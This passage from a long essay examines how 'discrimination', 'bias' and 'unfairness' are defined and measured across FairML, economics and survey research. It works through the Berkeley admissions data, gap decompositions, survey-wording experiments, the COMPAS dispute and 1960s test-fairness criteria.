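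According to Kohler-Hausmann, an experiment that did manage to remove everything race affects would detect only a dislike of certain physical features, much like a dislike of freckles. Turning people away for their freckles is irrational and unkind, but it would hardly justify constitutional amendments and government agencies. Racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the history and social meaning of race, which the experiment would have removed.

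She also describes a man and a woman who wear identical skirts and apply for jobs with the same résumé. If employers prefer the woman, the experiment alone cannot show that they discriminated against the man, because that depends on whether it is fair to expect men and women to dress differently at work.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks audits can still be good evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason. Most people already agree that applicants with the credentials used in these audits should get the same response, whatever their race. The design therefore includes a judgement about merit, even though the researchers report only a difference between groups.

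A common reply is that researchers need to change only what the employer perceives, not anybody's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study the causal effects of race, and examine whether the effect of perceiving race is equivalent to discrimination. The reply preserves the basic finding, since the researchers assigned the names at random and employers called Emily more often than Lakisha. But the objection still limits what an audit can rule out, because an employer that treats identical résumés identically might still disadvantage black applicants through the schools it prefers or the people it asks for referrals.

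Often there is also no single person to test. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, New York police stops of black and Latino residents depended on where commanders sent officers and how they measured productivity, as well as on what each officer did. An experiment on individual officers would miss much of that.

Even the car audit required a decision about what race includes. The researchers standardised clothes and behaviour but not accents. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends this on the grounds that accent is part of how people understand race. The chapter also describes an alternative, in which testers bargain as they naturally would and the researchers record the whole price gap, including any penalty for a group's way of speaking or negotiating. The chapter presents neither approach as better.

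FairML researchers face the same problem when they ask what a system would have decided if somebody's race had been different. An essay published by Phenomenal World (2019) describes one such method, which "toggled" race between white and black at the top of a causal diagram and followed the effects down various paths. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, applies Kohler-Hausmann's objection to these methods. A program can easily change the entry in the race column, but somebody has to decide which other columns should change with it.

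### Where women applied at Berkeley

Most records of real decisions do not come from experiments. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more women.

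The researchers defined "bias" as a "pattern of association" between the decision and the applicant's sex that was unlikely to result from chance alone. They defined "discrimination" as a decision influenced by sex when sex is "immaterial to the qualifications for entry". Bias in this sense resembles a failure of demographic parity, with a test for chance added. Finding bias gave them a reason to look for discrimination but did not prove it.

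Departments made most of the admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible for the shortfall of 277 women. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, and together these had admitted 26 fewer women than expected. Six departments showed a bias against men and had admitted 64 fewer men than expected. These results did not seem to account for the overall shortfall of women.

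This happened because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would have admitted at its own overall rate, and found that the departments together had admitted about 60 more women than expected. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

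This does not rule out discrimination by individual departments, because the analysis assumes that the men and women who applied to a department were equally qualified, which the researchers said would be very difficult to check. If the women were better qualified, a department with equal admission rates could still have discriminated against them. Comparing admission rates within departments also does not explain why women applied where they did. Bickel and colleagues suspected that upbringing and earlier education had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. Young might have called that structural injustice, even if no admissions committee did anything wrong.

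### Explained and unexplained gaps

In a simpler, invented example, Department A admits 60% of its applicants and Department B admits 20%. Of 100 men, 80 apply to A and 20 to B. Of 100 women, 20 apply to A and 80 to B.

| | Admitted by A | Admitted by B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52% |
| Women | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28% |

The overall gap is 24 percentage points, although each department treats men and women the same. Bickel and colleagues invented a similar pair of departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", and called both "absolutely fair" to their applicants.

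The FairML researchers Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders would call the whole gap between the groups "discrimination" and then ask how much of it has an acceptable explanation. Their 2013 paper, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, distinguishes "explainable" from "illegal" discrimination. Their earlier paper, *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, criticized existing methods for trying to remove all discrimination even when another attribute, such as education, could explain part of it. Here the choice of department explains all 24 points of the gap.

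Their complaint makes practical sense. Suppose the university required equal overall admission rates for men and women, and Department B had to achieve this by changing only how it treated women. It would have to admit 50% of female applicants but only 20% of male applicants. Many people would call that discrimination in the ordinary sense, whereas neither department had caused the original gap by treating men and women differently.

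But the term "explainable discrimination" will confuse readers who think of discrimination as treatment based on group membership, because they would say neither department discriminated. The gap might still be unfair, for example if schools had discouraged girls from studying the subjects department A requires, or if the university gave department B too few places because it took women's subjects less seriously.

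A factor can explain a gap statistically without justifying it. Suppose the 200 people are employees seeking promotion, and a manager who dislikes women has rated 80 of the men and 20 of the women "excellent". The firm promotes 60% of the people with that rating and 20% of the rest. The figures are the same as before, and the ratings explain the whole gap, but the manager discriminated in giving them. Someone therefore has to judge which explanations are legitimate before the calculation begins.

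The calculation itself can also be ambiguous. Now let Department A admit women at 50% while still admitting men at 60%. Women's overall rate falls to 26%, and the gap grows to 26 points. Economists often divide such gaps with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published it in 1973 to study differences in wages. In this example, the explained part is the gap that the different choices of department would produce if men and women faced the same admission rates:

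explained part = (0.8 − 0.2) × A's rate + (0.2 − 0.8) × B's rate

B's rate is 20% for both men and women, but A's is 60% for men and 50% for women, so the explained part of the 26-point gap depends on which rate is used for A. Using the men's rate explains 24 points and leaves 2 unexplained. Using the women's rate explains 18 and leaves 8. Using the average of the two, 55%, explains 21 and leaves 5.

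All three answers are arithmetically correct. The 2 points reflect the places women actually lost, since 20 women applied to A and a rate 10 points lower meant two fewer places for them. The 8 points are what women would have lost if 80 of them had applied to A, as 80 men did. Someone working out compensation for the applicants might prefer the smaller figure, while someone judging how harshly A treats women might object that it looks small only because few women applied there.

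The choice also matters with real records. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. The largest of them admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male ones. When Freedman and colleagues weighted each department by its total number of applicants, the rates became 39% for men and 43% for women. Their figures also allow the other two calculations:

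| Whose applications supply the weights | Unexplained gap, invented departments | Unexplained gap, six Berkeley departments |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 2 points against women | About zero |
| Everybody's | 5 points against women | About 4 points in favour of women |
| Men's | 8 points against women | About 7 points in favour of women |

None of the weightings shows an unexplained gap against women in these Berkeley departments, and some, but not all, show a considerable gap in women's favour.

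Racial gaps in car prices are similarly ambiguous. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso used sales records to show that black and Hispanic customers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and the difficulty of searching for a better price explained 65% of that gap. They found no evidence of statistical discrimination by race.

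This need not contradict the audit. Ayres and Siegelman gave every tester the same script and warned that their results might not apply to ordinary car buyers, who may bargain differently. The sales records include those differences. The buyer also still pays the explained $260. Someone who pays more because he can't easily visit a second dealer might call that unfair whatever his race.

### Adding earlier discrimination

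Economists have recently tried to measure some of the discrimination that audits miss by holding people's records constant. Bohren, Hull and Imas divide total discrimination, the difference in how a decision-maker treats equally qualified people from two groups, into direct and systemic parts. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between people whose records also look the same, which is what a résumé audit tries to measure. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total, and can arise when employers use criminal records that reflect discriminatory policing.

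In a hypothetical example, 100 white and 100 black applicants are all equally qualified, but discriminatory policing has left 10 of the white applicants and 30 of the black applicants with criminal records. An employer interviews 50% of applicants without a record and 10% of those with one, regardless of race.

- White applicants get 46 interviews: 45 for the 90 people without records and 1 for the other 10.
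- Black applicants get 38 interviews: 35 for the 70 people without records and 3 for the other 30.

Total discrimination is 8 percentage points, all of it systemic. An audit that sent matching résumés would find none of it, because this employer treats matching résumés the same. If the employer also interviewed only 40% of black applicants without records, the interview rate for all black applicants would fall to 31% and total discrimination would rise to 15 points. Direct discrimination would account for 7 or 9 of those points, depending on which group's mix of records is used as the weights. The more inclusive definition therefore does not remove the ambiguity found in the two departments.

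The concept of total discrimination brings economics closer to FairML, because equal opportunity also compares qualified people regardless of whether their records look alike. When everyone in the comparison is equally qualified, a violation of equal opportunity is total discrimination in this sense. A FairML researcher who found the 8-point gap and called it discrimination would be using the word much as these economists do, but not as people who reserve it for treatment based on race do.

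Qualification is hard to measure. If an employer judges it by past experience, and earlier employers discriminated, the measure already reflects some of that discrimination. If a researcher instead counts people as equally qualified when they had equal potential at birth, the measured injustice also includes the effects of unequal schools. This choice determines how much of people's histories the method includes, but the method still compares groups, so it can miss favouritism within a group.

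### Sentences after a football loss

Researchers can detect arbitrary treatment directly by testing whether something that should not affect a decision does. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan did this in their study, mentioned earlier, of Louisiana's juvenile courts after unexpected football losses. *Testing discrimination in practice* explains that this is a natural experiment, because the football results created conditions similar to those of an experiment without the researchers controlling them. Because the study compares weeks, it can reveal unfairness to teenagers of every race.

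Such studies can mislead if the cases also differ. In a study of parole hearings, favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero just before the judges' food break, then returned to about 65% afterwards. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats the study as a warning because the cases heard just before a break may differ from the others, although many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsh. The football study is more convincing on this point because an unexpected defeat is unlikely to change which teenagers come to court that week, and a change in the cases would not explain why only judges who had attended the university became harsher.

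The larger increase for black defendants may mean that the judges' moods led to discrimination as well as arbitrariness. But it could also have arisen because black teenagers were more often involved in the kinds of cases where judges have the most freedom to be harsh. Only the first explanation is discrimination under a narrow definition, but the second might also count under a broader one, such as that of Bohren and colleagues, if earlier discrimination had affected which cases reached court.

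An ordinary comparison of racial groups could easily miss all of this. Suppose that teenagers in equally serious cases normally get 100 days in custody, and that half the defendants are black. After an unexpected loss, white defendants get 105 days and black defendants get 109, an average increase of 7%, as in the study. If this happens in one week of a 50-week court year, the average racial gap over the year is less than a tenth of a day. A court that noticed the gap could close it by also giving white defendants 109 days after a loss, but then every defendant sentenced that week would serve nine extra days because of a football match.

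## Surveys and experiments on how people use the words

Researchers who run audits or study court records decide what counts as discrimination. In surveys, respondents make part of that decision, so the word used in a question can change the result.

### Asking about discrimination or unfair treatment

*"Discrimination" versus "Unfair Treatment"* (Grollman and Hagiwara, 2019) compared two national surveys of American adults. The National Survey of Midlife Development in the United States (MIDUS) had 1,794 usable respondents from 2004 to 2006, and the Health and Retirement Study (HRS) had 6,153 respondents from 2006 and 2007.

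Both surveys covered major events, such as losing a job, and everyday ones, such as poor service in shops. For major events, MIDUS respondents counted how many times in their lives people had discriminated against them because of race, gender, age or another characteristic. They had to enter zero if an event happened for any other reason. HRS respondents instead said whether they had ever experienced events such as being "unfairly denied" a promotion by an employer.

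| Experience | MIDUS ("discrimination") | HRS |
|---|---|---|
| Any everyday mistreatment | 60% | 73% |
| Any major event | 39% | 30% |
| Fired | 16% | 18% |
| Not hired | 19% | 9% |
| Denied a promotion | 23% | 10% |
| Denied a home | 9% | 2% |
| Denied a bank loan | 14% | 5% |
| Hassled or abused by the police | 12% | 5% |

After Grollman and Hagiwara adjusted for race, age, education, income and other characteristics, reports of everyday mistreatment were 29% lower in MIDUS than in HRS, while reports of major events were 56% higher.

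The HRS question on everyday incidents listed them and asked how often they happened, whereas the MIDUS question called the same incidents "types of discrimination". That label plausibly discouraged people from mentioning a waiter who was rude to everybody. Because the HRS question used neither "discrimination" nor "unfair treatment", the everyday result does not really compare the two terms.

The result for major events is harder to explain. If discrimination is one kind of unfairness, anyone who lost a promotion through discrimination also lost it unfairly, so the question about unfairness should get at least as many positive answers, but it got fewer than half as many. Grollman and Hagiwara suggest that questions about jobs may remind some white respondents of affirmative action, which those respondents regard as discrimination against white people. It may also have mattered that HRS respondents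 had to give the year of the latest event and were ten years older on average.

Nobody randomly assigned respondents to the two wordings, so other differences between the surveys could explain some of these gaps. But Grollman and Hagiwara found that the surveys produced similar results for several other bad experiences, such as physical attacks and the death of a child, which makes the wording a more likely explanation. They still call their study exploratory and recommend giving each wording to a random half of the same sample.

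White respondents (6,461 people) accounted for most of the wording effect. The study found no clear effect among black (690) or Latino (449) respondents, but with samples this small it could easily have missed a moderate one.

An earlier comparison, *Measuring Perceived Mistreatment* (Barkan, 2018), gives percentages by race from the first wave of MIDUS (1995 and 1996) and the National Survey of American Life (NSAL, 2001 to 2003). The two surveys listed almost identical everyday incidents, but the NSAL's opening question did not mention discrimination. The percentages below are for people who reported an incident at least "sometimes" in MIDUS or at least a few times a year in the NSAL.

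| Incident | Black, MIDUS | Black, NSAL | White, MIDUS | White, NSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less courtesy than others get | 38.8% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Poorer service | 46.1% | 40.0% | 5.4% | 21.6% |
| People act as if you are not smart | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.3% | 26.2% |
| Threats or harassment | 8.3% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Average of all nine incidents | 35.8% | 33.7% | 7.9% | 22.6% |

On these averages, black respondents reported mistreatment 4.5 times as often as white respondents in MIDUS, but only 1.5 times as often in NSAL. (The nine separate figures for white MIDUS respondents actually average 7.0%, which would make the first ratio slightly larger.)

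Barkan concludes that the word "discrimination" may have led white people to leave out mistreatment they had experienced. Grollman and Hagiwara worry instead that a neutral question makes the racial gap in discrimination look too small. They and Barkan want to measure different things. For example, a waiter who insults everyone is relevant to a researcher studying how rudeness affects health, but not to one studying racial discrimination.

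This comparison was not randomised either, and the answer scales differed. Someone who is insulted a few times a year might well choose "rarely" in MIDUS and so not be counted. That could affect white respondents more if their experiences were less frequent. Grollman and Hagiwara also point out that the white people in NSAL came from predominantly black neighbourhoods. Barkan, too, called for a randomised test.

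### Why some questionnaires leave the cause until later

In a one-stage design, researchers ask about an event and its cause together, as in "Were you ever fired from a job because of your race?" In a two-stage design, they first ask whether the event happened, then ask those who say yes what they think the reason was.

The woman at the imaginary firm who lost a promotion to the manager's nephew would answer no to a one-stage question about race or sex, so the survey would not record her complaint. In a two-stage survey, she could say that the firm had unfairly denied her a promotion and then give nepotism as the reason. The researcher could then count her complaint as one of unfairness but not of discrimination.

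These questions were also designed to avoid missing discrimination. People may not know why an employer rejected them, or may think an incident too trivial to call discrimination. According to Grollman and Hagiwara, two-stage questions produce higher and perhaps more accurate estimates. But these questions rely on people's guesses about other people's motives, and Barkan notes that respondents may blame their race or weight when the real reason was something else.

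MIDUS and HRS respondents both gave reasons afterwards, but the MIDUS question had already asked only about discrimination. HRS respondents were more likely than MIDUS respondents to blame their personal appearance or to volunteer a reason not on the list, as one would expect if a more open question leads people to report complaints that have little to do with race or sex.

David Williams, who developed the scales behind both surveys, and his colleagues have recommended the phrase "unfair treatment" because "discrimination" is emotionally charged. They treat it as a more neutral way to ask about much the same experiences. The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger disagrees, and Grollman and Hagiwara quote her objection that "random acts of unfair treatment do not constitute discrimination". She treats unfairness as the wider idea, a distinction that not all researchers in her field make.

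In 2001 the psychologists John Gomez and Steven Trierweiler tested the two terms on small samples of college students. According to Grollman and Hagiwara, black students and white women reported more everyday mistreatment when the questions mentioned "discrimination" than when they mentioned "unfair treatment". The national surveys found the opposite for everyday mistreatment. One possible reason is that the students' questions already specified race or gender as the cause. This would have kept students from counting unfair treatment with other causes, such as general rudeness or nepotism, so the broader term would no longer have drawn more reports.

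Some people also report discrimination without reporting unfair treatment. In a study of Asian Americans that Grollman and Hagiwara cite, half the respondents reported unfair treatment but no racial discrimination, and 30% reported racial discrimination but no unfair treatment. Nobody should be in the second group if people think of discrimination as a kind of unfair treatment and have the same events in mind when answering both questions. The two questions may have prompted different memories, or many people may not relate the words the way published definitions do.

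The wording also affected how strongly people's answers were related to their health. In HRS, each additional type of major event was associated with a 16% higher psychological distress score, compared with about 6% in MIDUS. Grollman and Hagiwara suggest that people may protect their self-esteem by blaming a setback on discrimination rather than on themselves. But distress may also make people more likely to remember mistreatment.

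On physical health, Grollman and Hagiwara's text contradicts their estimates. They write that major "discrimination" had the stronger link with poor health, but in their model, each type of major event was associated with 14% lower odds of a better health rating in HRS and only about 4% lower odds in MIDUS (0.86 × 1.12 ≈ 0.96). They also report no link between major discrimination and self-rated health when they analysed MIDUS alone.

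### Can "discriminatory" still be neutral?

Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination is wrong by definition. On one view, it is, so "wrongful discrimination" is redundant, like "unmarried bachelor". On the other, discrimination means treating people differently because of certain social traits, and doing so may be wrong, harmless or even required. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) tested which view fits ordinary English in *Wrongful discrimination*.

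The researchers first searched a large collection of news articles published since 2010 for adjectives joined to "discriminatory" by "and", as in "unjust and discriminatory". People tend to join words of similar tone this way. A standard word list rates the tone of adjectives from −1 to +1. The 20 most common partners of "discriminatory" averaged −0.51, while those of "selective", which describes something similar without the criticism, averaged +0.11.

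Older texts show that the use of "discrimination" has changed. In the early nineteenth century, American writers most often put approving adjectives such as "nice", "just" and "careful" before the word. In 1846, for example, a reviewer praised someone for summing up a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". From the 1860s, "unjust" and "unfair" became the most common adjectives. They became less common from the 1930s, when "racial" took their place. Willemsen and colleagues infer that writers stopped adding "unjust" because the noun had come to express the criticism by itself. The pattern could also partly reflect a change in what writers were discussing, since "racial" identifies a topic rather than expressing a judgement.

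Two experiments tested the present meaning more directly, using what philosophers of language call cancellability: whether a speaker can deny something their words suggest without contradicting themselves. If somebody says that some of the guests left, listeners will probably assume that others stayed. But the speaker can add "in fact, they all left" without contradiction, so that assumption is not part of what "some" means. A speaker who calls a man a bachelor can't add that he is married without contradiction, because "unmarried" is part of what "bachelor" means.

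Participants therefore read a sentence such as "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong" and rated how contradictory it was, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely). In other versions, the speaker denied saying anything negative. The researchers randomly assigned the adjective, the type of denial, and whether the sentence was about a company's policy or somebody's behaviour. The second experiment, with 1,256 participants, produced these average ratings:

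| Adjective | Speaker denies that it is morally wrong | Speaker denies any criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, new, common | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Selective | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Unfair, disrespectful, offensive | 3.81 | 6.94 |
| Discriminatory | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| Racist, sexist, homophobic | 7.23 | 6.26 |

Willemsen and colleagues' conclusion that the descriptive use of "discriminatory" is "a thing of the past" is too strong, although their experiments do show that the word differs greatly from "selective". A rating of 6 is only one point above the middle of the scale, and individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was about 3), so a sizeable minority probably saw little contradiction. In the first experiment, with 1,019 participants, the rating for behaviour that was "discriminatory" but "not morally wrong" averaged 5.05, indistinguishable from the midpoint.

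The experiments suggest that a newspaper reader who comes across the FairML phrase "explainable discrimination" will probably take it as an attempt to excuse wrongdoing, though the phrase need not imply any. They cannot show that an engineer who uses "discrimination" in the neutral sense is misusing English, because specialists still use that sense and none of the sentences in the experiments was about a classifier or a medical test.

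People fairly readily accepted that something could be unfair, disrespectful or offensive without being morally wrong, but they found this much harder to accept of something discriminatory. The table row for "unfair" gives an average for all three adjectives, so it does not isolate "unfair". Still, the result suggests that a researcher who replaces "unfair" with "discriminatory" may be making a narrower and more serious accusation.

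### When group treatment seems fair

In the experiments on "discriminatory", participants were given the word and asked what it implied. In *Profit vs morality*, Bunel and Tovar (2019) instead described unequal treatment and asked what would be fair. About 1,100 students at three French universities read about a human restaurant manager on a distant planet who has to hire ten waiters from twenty applicants. In most versions, the applicants are ten Tenkas and ten Tokrins, two alien races that the manager likes equally. The students were asked how many Tenkas it would be fair to hire.

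Each student read one of fifteen versions, chosen at random. The versions varied in three ways:

- Why hiring Tenkas might cost money: customers dislike them, the manager cannot tell good alien waiters from bad ones, or he has heard a rumour that more Tenkas are bad waiters.
- How many customers he stands to lose: a quarter, half or three-quarters.
- Whether a respected leader has spoken: not at all, in favour of equal hiring, or in favour of preference for Tenkas.

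Bunel and Tovar counted students as accepting discrimination if they thought it fair to hire three or fewer Tenka. Of the 556 students whose version of the story had no leader, 40% gave such an answer, and 15% thought it fair to hire one Tenka or none. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, 78% of the 556 said that unequal treatment exists in their country and is unfair, but 39% of these students still accepted discrimination in the story.

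The share of students who accepted discrimination rose from 33% when the restaurant stood to lose a quarter of its customers to 46% when it stood to lose three-quarters. Most of the increase came from the versions with hostile customers, where the share rose from 32% to 59%. When the restaurant stood to lose half its customers, a leader's call for preference reduced acceptance from 41% to 29%. A call for equal hiring reduced it to 33%, though chance could explain that drop.

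Acceptance also depended on the reason for the loss. Overall, 47% of the students accepted discrimination that catered to customers' dislike, 43% accepted it when the manager could not judge alien applicants, and 29% accepted it when he relied on the rumour. Students may have reacted to the quality of the manager's evidence, since the customers' dislike was certain to cost money and the rumour might have been false. The results therefore do not establish that people object more to statistical discrimination than to discrimination that serves other people's tastes.

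Bunel and Tovar interpret the answers as a choice of profit over morality, but this interpretation does not fit all of them. In the versions with hostile customers, hiring any Tenkas drives away the stated share of customers. A student who answered two or three was therefore recommending neither equal treatment nor the profitable option, and perhaps wanted a compromise.

These results are consistent with the finding that "discriminatory" sounds like a condemnation. The students did not have to call the manager's decision discriminatory, and people who approve of unequal treatment may avoid the word. If so, nearly everyone who is asked in a survey whether discrimination is wrong will say yes, and their answers will reveal little about which treatment they object to.

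### Luck, performance and history

People also judge inequalities unfair when no group is involved. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden had Americans and Norwegians decide whether to redistribute earnings between two workers who had done an online job. The researchers randomly varied whether luck or performance had determined who earned more, and whether redistributing the money would reduce the total. In both countries, people accepted much more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck. The cost of redistribution had less effect on their choices. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians did.

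The participants did not need to know either worker's race or sex to find the division unfair. This supports the wide meaning of unfairness, and in particular equity theory's idea that rewards should match contributions. It is weaker evidence about the candidate from the bad school, because a brief online task does not show how one worker came to perform better. People who accept inequality based on performance in the task might object if they learned that only the winner had been trained.

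Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, examined how a group's history of marginalisation or privilege affects such judgements. In two experiments, 1,193 people in the United States read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for job interviews or defendants for release on bail. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four descriptions. The algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups among people with similar records in the first, favoured historically privileged groups in the second, and treated all groups equally in the third. The fourth gave no information about groups.

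The researchers called the first three algorithms "affirmative", "discriminatory" and "fair", but left the first two labels out of the descriptions to avoid influencing participants. Participants rated fairness from 0 to 6. The algorithm that treated groups equally scored highest in both experiments, ahead of the affirmative one by 1.2 points for hiring and 2.0 for bail. The affirmative algorithm scored 0.9 points above the discriminatory one for hiring, but for bail the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

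Opinions of equal treatment did not vary with politics. In the hiring experiment, though, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more. In the bail experiment, opinions of that algorithm did not clearly differ by politics, but participants who were not white rated it as fairer than white participants did. Liberals also named more groups when asked who had been historically marginalised. The experiments could not randomly assign politics or race, so these findings are correlations. The American sample also leaned slightly liberal.

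The researchers also varied whether participants first considered how fair such decisions are in the country, and whether they read two paragraphs about past discrimination. Neither made a detectable difference. The bail experiment is the better test of the paragraphs' effect, because in the hiring experiment the participants who read them were recruited a week later than the others.

Lima and colleagues reserve the word "discriminatory" for the algorithm that favours privileged groups. Both unequal algorithms would count as discriminatory if the word required only treating people worse because of their group, since each passes over some people for that reason. Many participants in the hiring experiment evidently saw a moral difference between the two. The researchers use "fair" to mean only that an algorithm ignores group membership among people with similar records, so the experiments did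 not test what people think of favouritism within a group.

### What researchers themselves mean

No one appears to have surveyed or interviewed FairML researchers and social scientists about what they mean by these words. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether academics share the ordinary usage they found. Laypeople's answers cannot settle this, because specialists learn technical meanings during their training. The closest substitutes are reviews of published definitions, such as Valença and de Souza Santos's comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, but these cover what researchers write in papers, not how they understand one another.

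The questionnaires offer some indirect evidence of how social scientists use the words. MIDUS and HRS both adapted their everyday items from the "Everyday Discrimination Scale", but the HRS version does not mention discrimination. Researchers who ignore the follow-up question about reasons can add up reports of discourtesy and poor service and publish the total as a measure of discrimination. Doing so blurs the same distinction that critics accuse FairML of ignoring.

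## Disputes in which the fields misunderstood each other

The best-documented published dispute is about COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. In 2016 a newsroom called it biased against black defendants, while its developer and three criminologists said it was not. Both sides relied mostly on the same records.

### The quarrel over COMPAS

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of people held in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. In this dispute "reoffending" nearly always means a new arrest. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, the developer, labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* combines medium and high into "higher risk" and gives these figures:

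| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders scored higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders scored low (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

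The story that ProPublica published in May 2016 emphasised the two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants.

Northpointe's reply relied on the last row, arguing that a test that is right equally often for every group cannot be biased. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the company also accused the journalists of confusing "Model Errors" with "Target Population Errors". Both are rates for the same mistakes, calculated from different totals. The 805 black defendants wrongly scored as higher risk were 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores. For the 349 white defendants wrongly scored as higher risk, the figures were 23% and 41%. The error rate was higher for black defendants by ProPublica's measure and slightly higher for white defendants by Northpointe's.

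In September 2016 the criminologists joined in. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, complained that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias, which three American professional associations publish for educational and psychological tests. Under these standards, the main question is whether a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in each group. They found that it roughly did:

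| COMPAS category | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues also fitted statistical models relating the score to reoffending, and compared the slope and intercept for black and white defendants. The slope is how quickly the risk of reoffending rises with the score, and the intercept is the level from which it starts. If both are the same for the two groups, a score of 7 corresponds to the same risk for a black defendant as for a white one. The researchers found no significant racial difference in slope or intercept, and concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

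Their own figures nevertheless confirm ProPublica's main finding. On a slightly smaller sample, they calculated false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. They objected to combining the medium and high categories, so they repeated the calculation counting only "high" scores as high risk. The rates fell to 14% and 5%, which is a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

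ProPublica was also wrong when it told Northpointe that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. In its own table, 59% of the higher-scoring white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of the higher-scoring black defendants. ProPublica had inferred the claim from the likelihood ratio, which does not account for how common reoffending is in each group.

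ProPublica also made an error in its dataset. It kept some reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, but dropped people with equally short records who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly affects the false positive rates behind ProPublica's headline, but it does change the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which Northpointe cited in its defence.

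### A definition from the 1960s

The criminologists' standard goes back to research on the SAT, the American college admissions test. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a group if it consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for that group's members (see also Cleary, 1968).

To apply the definition, a researcher finds the line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone who scores 500. If black students with that score actually average 2.8, the test is biased against them, and if they average 2.2, it is biased in their favour. Cleary found no significant difference between black and white students at two eastern colleges. At a third, in the southwest, the predictions for black students were too high, so she described the test as slightly biased in their favour.

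Bias in this sense is close to statistical bias, but Cleary added that the word might also suggest unfairness, particularly when the predictions are too low. A difference in two groups' average scores is not bias by this definition, which is why Flores and colleagues called it "not true at all" that such a difference is bias.

Cleary's definition was one of many. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 led American researchers to ask whether tests for jobs and college places were discriminatory. Over the next decade they proposed several criteria that FairML researchers later reinvented:

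| Proposed by | Requirement | Closest term in FairML |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Guion, 1966 | People equally likely to succeed in a job are equally likely to get it | Individual fairness |
| Anne Cleary, 1966 | Predictions are not consistently too high or too low for a group | Calibration |
| Robert Thorndike, 1971 | The number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same in each group | None in common use |
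| Nancy Cole, 1973 | People who would succeed have the same chance of selection in each group | Equal opportunity |
| Robert Linn, 1973 | Those selected succeed equally often in each group | Predictive parity |

Guion called a violation of his requirement "unfair discrimination", although the requirement doesn't mention groups. A manager who promoted his nephew over an equally promising colleague would violate it. So at least one specialist in employment testing used "discrimination" for a wrong that many social scientists would call unfair but not discriminatory.

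Thorndike objected to Cleary's approach partly because it assumed that the outcome, such as college grades, was a perfect and unbiased measure. He also thought fairness depended on how an institution used a test, whereas Cleary treated bias as a property of the test. The two sides in 2016 differed in a similar way. Flores and colleagues examined what a score predicts and left it to social policy to decide whether courts should use such scores. ProPublica examined what happened to people once a cutoff had divided them into low and higher risk.

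In 1971 Richard Darlington wrote Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria in the same notation and proved that they conflict. A test can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or if group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Researchers showed much the same about COMPAS 45 years later.

The professionals' preferred definitions did not satisfy everybody even then. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a halt to standardised tests, which it said institutions used to justify denying people economic opportunities. Cole wrote in 2001 that the measurement profession and the general public often had conflicting views of fairness.

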